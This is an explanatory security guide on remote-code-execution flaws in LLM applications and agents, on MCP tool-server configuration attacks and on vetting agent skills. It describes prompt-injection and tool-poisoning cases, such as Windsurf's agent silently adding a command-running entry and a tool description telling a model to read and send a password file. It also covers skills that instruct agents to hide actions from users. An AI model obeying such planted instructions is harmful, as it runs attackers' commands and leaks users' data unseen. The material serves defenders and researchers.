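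The fix reversed the validator's approach, so it now accepts only listed kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and only listed functions. The only bare name an expression may use is the lambda's parameter, the `x` in the example. A list of forbidden attributes remains as a fourth layer, to block the climb through the classes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) describes only one code change, the blocking of dangerous attribute names, so a reader might think Microsoft had merely lengthened the old list.

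Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* gives the flaw a severity of 9.9 and reports that Microsoft released the fix in version 1.39.4 on 10 February 2026, with the advisory following nine days later. An agent was vulnerable if it used an earlier version of the Python package, searched the in-memory store with the default filter, and read text that an attacker could influence. For anyone who cannot upgrade, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) advises against using that store in production. Upgrading doesn't undo an earlier break-in, so Microsoft recommends checking whether the agent started any unexpected programs while it was vulnerable. Microsoft's account also covers CVE-2026-25592, a separate flaw in the .NET version that let the model write files outside its sandbox.

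### What automatic detectors find

Tracing by hand takes too long in a large library. LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files when Liu, Deng and colleagues made the first systematic search for these flaws, described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023). Their tool, LLMSmith, uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. It starts at the dangerous functions and works back, call by call, to the functions that application developers use. It extracted 51 such chains from 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. The team identified 20 flaws, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. Most chains were only a few calls long, so a reviewer who knew where to start could have followed them by hand.

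The team then attacked 51 public applications, 24 with published source code and 27 without. They succeeded against 17, running code on 16 and injecting database commands into the other. Seven of the 16 ran the code on a plain request, while the other nine required tricks to get past the model's instructions or a sandbox. The researchers chose applications that used vulnerable functions or had descriptions similar to those of applications that did, so the one-third success rate can't be generalized to all AI applications. The software also dates from the first year of the AI boom.

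A model without an interpreter may invent convincing output for a command that never ran, a difficulty the researchers faced that still matters to anyone testing an application from outside. They first asked for results that models of the time could not produce unaided, such as the hash of a random string, and only 20 of the 51 applications passed. Newer models may manage more without running code, so a better test is whether the application can cause an effect outside the conversation. The researchers tested this later in their procedure, once system commands had worked, by having the application contact a server they controlled.

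Python makes static analysis harder because a program can choose which function to call while it is running. One popular agent looked up a tool by the name in the model's answer and ran it. One of the agent's tools, which searched documents with permission checks, evaluated part of its argument as Python if the argument contained a certain keyword. No line in the program called that tool by name, so a detector that follows written calls would fail to trace the model's output to it.

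Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found this flaw by running the agent. They used AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that generates many inputs and monitors what each one does. It first locates the sinks and has a model write prompts likely to trigger the functions that lead there, based on the functions' names. It scores each prompt by how close the agent came to the sink and how well the prompt's meaning fits the target. Then it rewrites the highest-scoring prompts, either changing the request or working out what data would satisfy a condition in the code, such as the keyword above. It reports a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the sink.

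The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents, for at most $6.90 each in model fees. Among 828 sinks, it found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers showed that all 34 were exploitable. They had to get past the model's instructions or safety training for 14 of the flaws, and past a sandbox for five. Some developers had relied on a prompt for protection. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, had a prompt instructing its planner to reject requests with potential security risks.

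To see what AgentFuzz had missed, Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked 83 of the sinks it had passed as safe. They found one vulnerable sink, in the agent Devika. AgentFuzz missed it because it tests one prompt at a time, and Devika stored the attacker's text and ran it only during a second exchange. The same rate across all the sinks that AgentFuzz passed would mean about ten more flaws, though an estimate from a single case is very rough. The paper's recall figure of 97% is weaker evidence, because AgentFuzz itself found 34 of the 35 flaws in the reference set.

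A later comparison reversed the ranking. He and colleagues tested three tools on 35 publicly known flaws:

| Tool | Found of 35 in the AgentFuzz study | Found of 35 in the TaintP2X study |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 10, with 332 false alarms | 17 |
| AgentFuzz | 34, with no false alarms | 7 |
| TaintP2X | Not tested | 27 |

Each new tool outperformed the others on the set of flaws its own makers had assembled. Much of AgentFuzz's drop is because it needs an application it can run and interact with. Many of the known flaws are in libraries such as LangChain, and AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the 35. It found seven of the other 12. LLMSmith looks for only three dangerous functions, so it misses flaws that involve files, web requests or databases.

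TaintP2X can follow data across functions and needs no running application, so He and colleagues could apply it to 4,772 public repositories. It reported 101 paths in 75 projects. The team sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven. The other 33 may include real flaws, but nobody outside the team has confirmed them. Like LLMSmith, TaintP2X handles only Python and can lose track of data when a program imports modules or chooses functions as it runs.

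Agent Audit, by Zhang and colleagues, is a quick scanner for developers to run on every change, and it took less than a second on 22,000 lines of code. It also reads configuration files, including those for tool servers, and looks for exposed credentials. On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms, while the general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11. However, Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and much of Agent Audit's lead comes from checking tool-server configuration and credentials, which account for 22 of the flaws and where Semgrep found almost nothing.

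Agent Audit's tracing is the most limited of the four because it follows data only within a single function. It would probably miss an expression that is built in one function and evaluated in another. Its scoring can also hide a real flaw. A finding inside a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90, but a type check such as `isinstance` cuts this to a fifth, or 0.18, and Agent Audit suppresses anything below 0.30. Checking that a value is a string does not make it safe for `eval`, so reviewers should also look at the suppressed findings.

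A fast scanner should run in every build, and a fuzzer is worth running before release if the application can run in a test environment. A person should still read the remaining sinks, especially those that receive stored text or that the program calls through a name chosen at run time.

### Repairing the path

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,888 reported flaws in open-source AI components and found only 41 in which the attack depended on something a model did. Their dataset, LiLCVE, combines these with 75 flaws in similar software that needed no action by a model. Twenty of the 41 involved running generated code or expressions, seven involved generated database queries, seven involved misused tools, four involved unsafe display of the model's output, and three were in the code that parses that output. A reviewer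 who searched only for `eval` and `exec` could miss about half of the 41.

LiLCVE tests repair, so it can't show how well any tool detects flaws. Ma and colleagues gave descriptions of the flaws to 20 combinations of AI repair systems and models. A patch counted only if it stopped several versions of the attack and kept the normal features working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, about 11 percentage points less than for the other 75. The strongest combination did almost equally well on both groups, repairing 22 of the 41 and 42 of the 75. Other differences between the groups explain part of the average gap. The odds of repair were 42% lower for the 41 flaws before adjustment, and 22% lower after adjusting for programming language, severity and other factors together.

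Models have improved since, so these success rates will soon be out of date. The mistakes are more useful because human developers make them too. The most common mistake was a patch that kept the application working but blocked only part of the attack. In LlamaIndex, another library for building on language models, the model wrote database queries, and a malicious `ATTACH` command could create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). One AI-written patch rejected any query containing certain words, which also blocked harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the database calls before it carries out an action, to block the attach operation however the query is worded.

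There are four common ways to repair the code, and they leave an attacker with different amounts of control.

| Repair | What an attacker can still choose | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the evaluation | A value that the program handles as data | A calculator that uses a maths library | Features that relied on full Python disappear |
| Typed arguments | A value of the permitted type | Bisheng's numbers-only input | Developers must define each operation in advance |
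| Restricted grammar | Any expression in a small language | Semantic Kernel's filter since 1.39.4 | Every addition to the grammar needs review |
| Filter dangerous names | Anything that avoids the listed names | Semantic Kernel's filter before 1.39.4 | Attackers find omissions, and harmless input fails |

The best repair is to remove the evaluation, which is often possible. The hotel search only has to compare two pieces of text, which Python can do without evaluating either. For calculators, Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing `eval` with the maths library numexpr. This is sound advice for current versions, but an earlier version of numexpr allowed code execution through LangChain (CVE-2023-39631), so a reviewer should check how the replacement works and which version is installed.

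Typed arguments suit features with a fixed set of operations. The developer asks the model for a number, a date or one item from a list, and the program rejects everything else before using the value. In the sample of 83 sinks, four had such strict checks, and the researchers judged them secure. One was in Bisheng, an agent platform that still used `eval` but let only certain numeric values reach it. A free-text field is also safe if the program never interprets its contents. Type checks don't determine whether a user has permission to see a particular record.

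Some features do need expressions, such as a search that lets people combine conditions. In these cases, the program can parse the model's text into a syntax tree and accept only the few constructs the feature requires, as Semantic Kernel now does. This is safer than a blocklist because forgetting to allow a harmless construct makes a legitimate query fail, which users report, whereas a dangerous name missing from a blocklist goes unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

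Filtering names often fails because a full programming language offers many routes to the same operation. Every Python object links to its class, and from there a program can reach most other classes in memory, including ones that open files or start programs. Code can also assemble a forbidden name from fragments while it runs, so a scan of the text misses it. Installed libraries add more routes, and Liu, Deng and colleagues used one of them to get past LlamaIndex's fix for an earlier flaw. Because an attacker needs only one route, the person writing the filter has to anticipate all of them, including those in the next release of every library.

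LangChain's developers restricted the code PALChain could generate after CVE-2023-36258, but attackers could bypass that restriction (CVE-2023-44467) and the next one (CVE-2024-27444). He et al. found the same weakness in AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI that runs model-written code. Its filter blocked Python's usual function for opening files but overlooked an equivalent in another module, so a prompt asking for that equivalent was enough to write a file to the system.

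The position of a check also matters, because it should examine the exact value that the sink will use. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, an AI-written patch cleaned the model's HTML in the main message-handling code, but messages that were already wrapped in HTML bypassed this step. The correct patch cleaned everything at the point of display, after all the routes had met. The coding tool gpt-engineer made a related mistake by checking that a file path began with the project folder before resolving the `..` steps that lead to parent folders. A path could therefore pass the check and still lead outside the project folder.

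None of these repairs is enough for an assistant that has to run whatever analysis code the model writes. It needs a boundary outside the language, such as a container with few permissions. The rest of the application still needs tracing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found agents whose code tool ran in a container while other components, such as the parser for the model's answers, had dangerous sinks outside it.

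### Langflow: the same sink without a model

Langflow is a visual program for building agents and workflows out of connected nodes, which can contain Python. Users can make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without logging in. In CVE-2026-33017, the endpoint that builds public workflows also accepted an optional workflow definition from the visitor. Langflow used this definition instead of the stored workflow and passed the Python in its nodes to `exec` without a sandbox. An attacker could therefore run code on the server with one web request, without involving a model.

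The 2023 study by Liu, Deng and colleagues had already listed a similar flaw in another Langflow address, used for validating code, where submitted text could reach `exec`. Langflow's developers later put a login on that address to fix CVE-2025-3248, as GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026) notes. They couldn't repair the public address this way, because it is supposed to work without a login. A login also only limits who can reach a sink. For a public workflow, the natural repair is to build the stored version and ignore any definition a visitor sends.

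The advisory appeared on 17 March 2026, and some public sources gave the impression that version 1.8.2 was safe. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the security company JFrog tested that version and found it still exploitable. Version 1.9.0 came out on 14 April. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists every version before 1.9.0 as affected, so anyone who stopped at 1.8.2 needs to upgrade again.

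A detector that traces data only from model output would miss this flaw, because the dangerous text comes straight from the network. A reviewer who traces backward from `exec` would reach the public address whether or not the text passed through a model.

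## Connecting tool servers without letting configuration run commands

Langflow's public workflow address ran Python from strangers, and its settings page gave attackers another way to run code. Visitors could add an MCP tool server there and choose the command that started it. Many other applications had the same weakness, because MCP connects to local tools by starting a program.

### A local program or a network address

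With STDIO (standard input and output), the application starts the tool server as a program on its own machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the specification's page on this method, describes how the application writes each message as a line of text to the program's input and reads the replies from its output. There is no network port to protect and no login, which suits tools that work on a developer's own files.

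With Streamable HTTP, the tool server is already running, often on another company's computers, and the application sends it each message as a web request. Adding such a server doesn't start a program on the user's machine, although the server may still send the model malicious tool descriptions.

A STDIO server needs a configuration entry that tells the application what to start. The analyst with the failed import might have this one:

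```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "order-files": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["order_files.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The application uses `python` to run the script `order_files.py`, which then offers its tools to the agent. If someone changes `python` to `hostname` and removes the script's name, the application runs `hostname` instead, which prints the computer's name and exits. That output isn't a valid MCP message, so the application reports that the tool server failed to start, but the program has already run. The specification also recommends restarting a server that exits unexpectedly, so a planted command could run more than once.

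Cantina, a security company, points out that MCP's official Python library takes the command as plain text and uses it to launch a process. The library doesn't check that the program is a tool server, and could hardly do so before starting it. Anyone who can write the configuration entry can therefore run any program with the application's permissions, even if the model never calls a tool. Marimo's metadata flaw worked this way.

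### What OX Security tested

The security company OX Security found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users set up their own STDIO servers. Any command the researchers entered ran on the machine hosting the agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP libraries from Anthropic, which created the protocol. OX then looked for other applications that passed outsiders' input to the libraries, and published its findings on 15 April 2026.

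OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways an outsider could influence the configuration. The simplest was a settings page that accepted a command. Langflow gave a session token to any visitor who asked for one, and OX found 915 Langflow instances on the public internet. Bisheng, an agent platform, required an account but let anyone register.

Flowise and Upsonic, two other tools for building agents, permitted only certain programs. One was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages and has an option for running any other command. OX got past both allowlists by putting its command in the arguments to `npx`. An allowlist of program names gives little protection if a program on it can run any other command.

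Letta AI and DocsGPT offered only network connections on their web pages, but their servers still accepted STDIO entries. OX Security's researchers filled in the form, intercepted their own request and changed the connection type to STDIO. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security's report, calls this a simulated man-in-the-middle approach, but it is easier than that sounds because the attacker doesn't have to intercept anyone else's traffic.

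OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries, the directories where people find tool servers, and nine accepted it. The table gives the main cases, with the fixes that OX and the news site VentureBeat reported. Several entries date from April or May 2026, so the vendor's own advisory is the place to check which version to install.

| Product | How an outsider reached the configuration | Reported fix |
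|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Settings page, no login | Partial |
| GPT Researcher, CVE-2025-65720 | Settings page, or a malicious web page | None reported; 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, with an account | 1.83.7-stable |
| Bisheng, CVE-2026-33224 | Settings, with an account anyone could create | Patched, version not given |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments to a permitted program | Patched, but OX's version range is unclear |
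| Upsonic, CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments to a permitted program | A warning only, from 0.72.0 |
| DocsGPT, CVE-2026-26015 | Altered request | Patched; 0.15.0 affected |
| Letta AI | Altered request, with an account | Patched on Letta's own service |
| Windsurf, CVE-2026-30615 | Web content that the agent read | Unconfirmed on 1 May |

### Six services and 200,000 estimated instances

OX Security ran commands on six live services with paying customers, including Letta AI, and says the DocsGPT flaw also affected production servers. These tests are strong evidence that real companies made the mistake. The much larger numbers in OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are weaker evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over.

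The 150 million figure counts package downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million for the MCP Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models, and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for building tool servers, for a total of 152 million. But automated builds and mirrors inflate download counts, as Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes. Installing FastMCP also downloads the MCP library, so the total counts some installations twice. Many people who use LiteLLM never connect it to a tool server.

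To estimate the number of vulnerable instances, OX searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and counted 7,374 public servers. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX extrapolated from these to 200,000, but doesn't explain the ratio. A Shodan result can show that an application is reachable, but it usually takes a test to find out whether a stranger can change its configuration. The 200,000 figure is best treated as a guess at the upper limit.

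### Is it a flaw if the program is supposed to start?

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and described the design as a secure default, according to OX's report as quoted by flyingpenguin. On this view, the application has to control what goes into the entry because STDIO exists to launch programs. VentureBeat makes the technical case that restricting the programs would either break STDIO or move the danger into whatever program it launched. LangChain's developers also told OX that checking untrusted input was the application author's job.

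Anthropic's second reason for rejecting the finding, ITPro reported, was that changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". The makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, similarly said that a user must click to accept the edit.

Both arguments work for a developer who edits a configuration file on their own laptop. The developer can already run any program from a terminal, so the entry gives them no new power, and blocking unfamiliar commands would mostly obstruct legitimate tools. If an agent or an installer proposes the entry, asking for the developer's permission still protects them, provided they see the whole command and know it will run.

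A web service that accepts configuration from its users is different, because those users have no right to run programs on the company's server. Asking the user for permission is pointless when the user is the attacker. Anthropic's other argument is better, because the mistake does lie in the application that passed a stranger's text to the launcher. Smimite, who audited the tool server that comes with the security-management program CISO Assistant, also finds OX's technical result narrower than its headline suggests.

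But when this many developers make the same mistake, the libraries are probably partly at fault. OX proposed that the libraries accept only pre-approved entries, block high-risk programs, or require developers to set a "dangerous mode" flag before using commands that vary. Blocking programs by name would have the same problem as it did for Flowise, because so many real tool servers start with `python` or `npx`. The flag seems more worthwhile. A developer determined to let users enter commands could still set it, but others would see what they were about to do. The main drawback is that existing applications would have to change.

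Anthropic declined to change STDIO. Nine days after OX first made contact, the company updated the project's security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends both careful implementation and "clearer protocol specifications", which would take work from implementers and the protocol's maintainers.

### Why Windsurf's flaw was different

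Windsurf is a code editor whose agent could write to the editor's own MCP configuration file. In OX's demonstration, the victim visited an attacker's website and copied a prompt that looked legitimate. When Windsurf fetched the same site, it received different content with hidden instructions. The agent then added a STDIO entry to the file without showing the user the change, and Windsurf immediately ran the command in that entry. OX reported this in Windsurf version 1.9544.26.

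The argument from user permission fails here because no user gave permission. OX calls the attack "zero-click", but that is true only once the agent reads the page, because the victim had already visited the site and copied the prompt. OX's overview at one point also describes Cursor's flaw as zero-click, but according to the advisory, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one user action. Only Windsurf received a CVE number for this type of attack in OX's research.

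Requiring one click isn't always much better, because most people won't realize from a prompt about editing `mcp.json` that the edit will start a program. Model Context Protocol's proposal SEP-1024 addresses a similar problem in "one-click" installation, where a user presses a button and the application runs a command they never see. The proposal calls for applications to show the command and get consent before running it.

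### Flaws in the software that makes the connection

A fixed, harmless configuration entry doesn't protect the user if the connecting software is vulnerable. The program mcp-remote lets applications that only support STDIO use network servers. The application starts mcp-remote locally, and mcp-remote relays the messages. When a network server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote a web address to open. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed this address to the operating system's shell, so connecting to a malicious server was enough to run a command hidden in the address (CVE-2025-6514), as MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* explains.

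A login address can also cause harm even if it never reaches a shell. A malicious tool server can supply one that points inside the application's network, such as the address where cloud machines get their credentials. If the application fetches it, the reply may leak to the attacker in an error message. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends requiring HTTPS, refusing private network addresses, applying both rules to redirects, and sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

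MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, had a flaw that a website could exploit (CVE-2025-49596). The tool has a browser page and a helper process that can start STDIO servers. Before version 0.14.1, the helper didn't require a login, so a malicious page in the developer's browser could make it start any program. OX found a similar weakness in GPT Researcher. When someone ran it on their own machine, opening an attacker's page was enough to give the attacker a shell.

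As with the PyCharm flaw, a website can reach a service running on localhost because a web page's JavaScript runs on the developer's computer and can send requests from there. Browsers normally stop the page from reading the replies, but that doesn't help if the request alone starts a program. With DNS rebinding, an attacker can often read the replies too. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server, which supplies the page, and then to the developer's computer. The browser treats both as the same website, so it lets the page read the local service's replies.

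The service can stop this by checking the `Origin` header, which browsers attach to such requests to identify the website that sent them. A page can't change this header, so after a rebinding attack it still contains the attacker's domain, and the service can refuse the request. Programs other than browsers can send any `Origin` or leave it out, so the service also needs a login.

### What the current specification requires

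The July 2026 revision of MCP substantially changed network connections but still lets STDIO launch any command. In the specification, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a strong recommendation. The network rules below come mainly from Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026).

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Website origin | Check the `Origin` header on every connection, and refuse invalid ones | Must |
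| Local network servers | Listen only on localhost | Should |
| Login | Authenticate all connections | Should |
| Headers and message | Refuse a request if they disagree | Must |
| Access tokens | Refuse tokens issued for another service | Must |
| STDIO commands | No limit on which program may start | None |

The rule about headers exists because each request now names its tool twice, once in a header and once in the message. A company gateway that reads only the header might allow a request for `get_weather` when the message calls `execute_sql`. If the server acted on the message, the attacker would bypass the gateway. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that Akamai, a network security company, warned about such mismatches before the revision came out. Akamai also pointed out that the new design keeps more of a task's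 state with the client, where an attacker may be able to alter it. Servers therefore have to check any state that a client sends back.

SC Media's summary says the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", a standard for giving an application limited access without sharing a password. The transport page says only that servers should implement proper authentication, so a buyer shouldn't assume that every server following the specification has a login.

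The STDIO changes mostly concern how the two programs exchange messages, but one has a small side effect in the TypeScript library. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes an optional mode that starts an extra copy of a server to find out which protocol version it uses. A planted command would probably run during this check too. STDIO process isolation is a topic shared by Model Context Protocol's security and transports groups, but the specification doesn't require it.

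Libraries can also fail to follow the rules. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five advisories for the TypeScript library, described in KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One flaw could send a client's answers to a different client (CVE-2026-111770), and another made servers accept tokens meant for other services (CVE-2026-111771). Version 2.3.0 of the `server` package fixes both, and version 1.32.0 of the older `sdk` package also fixes the token flaw. Updating isn't enough for three of the five flaws. Developers also have to change their own code to fix the mixed-up answers and turn on a setting to enable the token check. The flaws affect HTTP connections, so servers that use only STDIO aren't affected.

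### A procedure for adding a tool server

1. Decide who may add one. On a shared service, only administrators should be able to define STDIO servers, and the server has to enforce this itself, since leaving the option off the web page didn't protect Letta AI. A service that needs only network tools should have STDIO removed from its code. On a laptop, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the configuration file unless a person approves the full command. The cost is that people wait longer for new tools.

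2. Fix the command and its arguments. Users pick a name such as "order-files" from a list, and the application looks up the program and arguments that an administrator stored for it. The entry should give the program's full path, so that a file with the same name in another folder can't take its place, as happened with nbconvert.

3. Run each local server under a separate account that can reach only the files the tool requires. The project's current policy, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, says plainly that STDIO is "not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever runs the server. A tool that reads order files has no use for the analyst's SSH keys. Many desktop applications start everything under the user's own account, so this may require a container or a small launcher program.

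4. Require a login for every network server, including those on localhost, and accept only tokens issued for that server. Some tool servers pass requests on to another company's service and use one identity there for all applications. That service may remember the user's earlier consent and skip the question when an attacker's application asks for access. The tool server must therefore ask the user itself, separately for each application.

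5. Check the `Origin` header against a short list of expected websites. A tester can send a request with a made-up origin, which the server should refuse with the error code 403.

6. Give the tool its own credentials with the least access that works, such as a read-only database account, and pass it only the environment variables it uses. It shouldn't forward the user's token to other services, because their logs would then show the wrong caller and a stolen token would open more doors. Separate credentials mean more secrets to renew and keep track of.

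Connections that people set up before these rules existed need the same review. VentureBeat suggests searching home directories and editor folders for files such as `mcp.json`, and checking which tool servers are running.

On a shared service, a tester can log in as an ordinary user and submit a STDIO entry that runs `hostname`, sending the request directly to the server instead of using the web page. The tester then has to check the machine's process log to see whether `hostname` ran, because vulnerable applications returned an error even after running the command.

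## Assessing a plugin or skill before installing it

Even if only administrators can add tool servers, they still have to decide which servers, plugins and skills to accept. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Suppose the analyst with the failed import finds a skill online that summarises spreadsheets of orders. Installing it would give the model a stranger's instructions, written as ordinary text in the skill's main file, SKILL.md. It might also put a stranger's programs on the laptop, with the analyst's access to files and networks.

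Reports about skills often blur the terms "vulnerable", "suspicious" and "malicious". A vulnerable skill contains a mistake or risky practice that an attacker could exploit. A suspicious skill contains something of unclear intent, such as unexplained scrambled text. A malicious skill is designed to harm its users. These definitions roughly follow *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which compared six skill scanners.

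### From insecure plugins to excessive agency

Researchers began examining AI plugins soon after ChatGPT began supporting them in 2023. That year, in *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner found plugins that asked for access to users' own servers, though they did not accuse the developers of malice. OWASP's first list of risks for language-model applications, also from 2023, included "insecure plugin design", meaning faults in the plugin itself, such as accepting any text as input or failing to check who was calling it.

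OWASP dropped that category from its 2025 list and expanded another, "excessive agency", because more applications were letting models act on their own. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. Even an email plugin with no flaws adds risk if the agent only needs to read order files. An assessor therefore has to examine both the package and everything it could reach once installed. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), OWASP now also publishes a separate top-ten list for agent skills. The risks it rates as critical include skills written to do harm and attacks on the supply chain.

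### Three threats and what exposes them

The most familiar threat is hidden executable code. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), from the security company Koi, describes a skill that searched a prediction market as advertised. About 180 lines into its code, it also fetched and ran commands from an attacker's server during each search. A reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed this. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that some skills can also run commands as soon as they load. The software packages that skills install can run scripts of their own. Reading every file that can run exposes such code if it is in the package. If the skill downloads its code later, the assessor has to run the skill to see what arrives, and the server may send different code another time.

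In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. For example, the description of an order lookup tool might include an instruction to read a password file first and send its contents along with the order number, while the analyst may see only the tool's name. Invariant Labs publicised the attack in April 2025, demonstrating it with a tool that added two numbers. The model receives the descriptions of all connected tools, so a poisoned description can change how it uses the other tools even if it never calls the poisoned one. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* uses the term more broadly, for any tampering with a tool that an agent already has, including its code and output. To find poisoned descriptions, an assessor should read the complete tool list that the application sends to the model, including the text about each argument, in an editor that shows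 invisible characters.

A skill can also cause harm without containing malicious code. Coding agents write and run programs, so an attacker can describe a harmful result in prose and let the agent write the code. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) presented such instructions as compliance rules. They tested three agents with three models on 600 tasks, and average success rates for running the attacker's commands ranged from 31% to 64%. Two scanners that had stopped up to 99.8% of more explicit attacks caught none of the first prose versions and at most a third of the refined ones.

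The experiment tested only two scanners and began with the skill already installed, but Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in a different scanner, skill-vetter. In 92 of its 177 misses, it detected the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out. An assessor can do better by working out what the agent would have to do to obey each instruction, and whether the user's task requires it. It also helps to run the skill with a real agent and read the code the agent writes.

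### The assessment in order

1. **Identify the publisher and the exact version.** The safest way to find a package is through a link on the vendor's own website, because attackers choose names that resemble popular ones. Koi found 29 malicious skills with names imitating ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Popularity is poor evidence of safety. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, a study by the security vendor Snyk, saw malicious skills with significant download counts and warned that publishers can inflate them. Reviews are scarce too. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found neither a star nor a comment on 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings. The assessor should record the version and a checksum of every file, because approval applies only to those files.

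2. **List everything that can run.** This includes scripts, installation steps, commands that run on loading, tool servers and anything the instructions say to download. It also includes hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill that installed a hook, after which every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. If the assessor can't open a file, the package shouldn't be approved until someone can.

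3. **Read the instructions and tool descriptions.** Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found that 84% of the harmful elements in 157 skills they judged malicious were in SKILL.md, against 8.5% in executable code. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends looking for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions from users or behave differently for certain inputs. The whole file needs reading. One scanner in the tests by Yang and colleagues missed some attacks because the instructions were too long for it to pass to its model.

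4. **Compare the requested access with the stated purpose.** For each permission, the assessor should find out whose data the skill would use, where the data would go, and whether the task requires this. The order-summary skill has to read a spreadsheet, but it has no obvious need for the internet. Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a similar skill whose last step uploads the spreadsheet to an outside address for "validation". Sensitive access can be innocent, though. A scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an API key to the service that had issued it, which is simply how the skill logs in. Anthropic advises extra care when a skill can both read files and use the network.

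5. **Run the package in isolation.** The test environment should contain fake credentials and record network connections, file changes and the programs that start. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times in this way, with varied inputs. *SkillSentry* (2026) adds a comparison that an assessor can make by hand, which is to run the same task with and without the skill. Any file access or connection that disappears without the skill needs a reason connected to the task. The test should use the same agent and model that employees will use, because a different model may ignore instructions that theirs would follow.

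6. **Record the decision and its limits.** Somebody other than the skill's author should make the decision. If approval depends on a change, the publisher or assessor should make that change before anyone installs the skill. In 19 of its misses, skill-vetter recognised the danger but advised users to install the skill after fixing it, so nothing actually blocked the unfixed version.

Isolation tests can easily miss attacks that wait for a trigger. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested each skill for 60 seconds, then examined 413 of the suspicious skills they could not confirm as malicious. They judged that 93% of these contained triggers that hadn't fired in that time. A skill that waits for a certain date, file or username could pass the test and cause harm later, though a trigger isn't necessarily malicious.

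An alarm during a test isn't proof of malice either. Of the 4,287 skills in the test, 762 set off at least one alarm, and the researchers confirmed 157 of those as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defenses.

### The malicious OpenClaw skills

In early 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and reported in early February that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools, automatic updaters and the like.

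The typical malicious skill had professional-looking documentation, with a "Prerequisites" section that told users to download a program or paste a command into a terminal before starting. On Macs, the command installed Atomic Stealer, a commercially sold program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows program came in a password-protected archive, which prevents antivirus software from scanning its contents. The malware was hosted on other websites, so an assessor who checked only the skill's own scripts would have found nothing wrong.

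By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. Other counts vary widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills attributed to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks.

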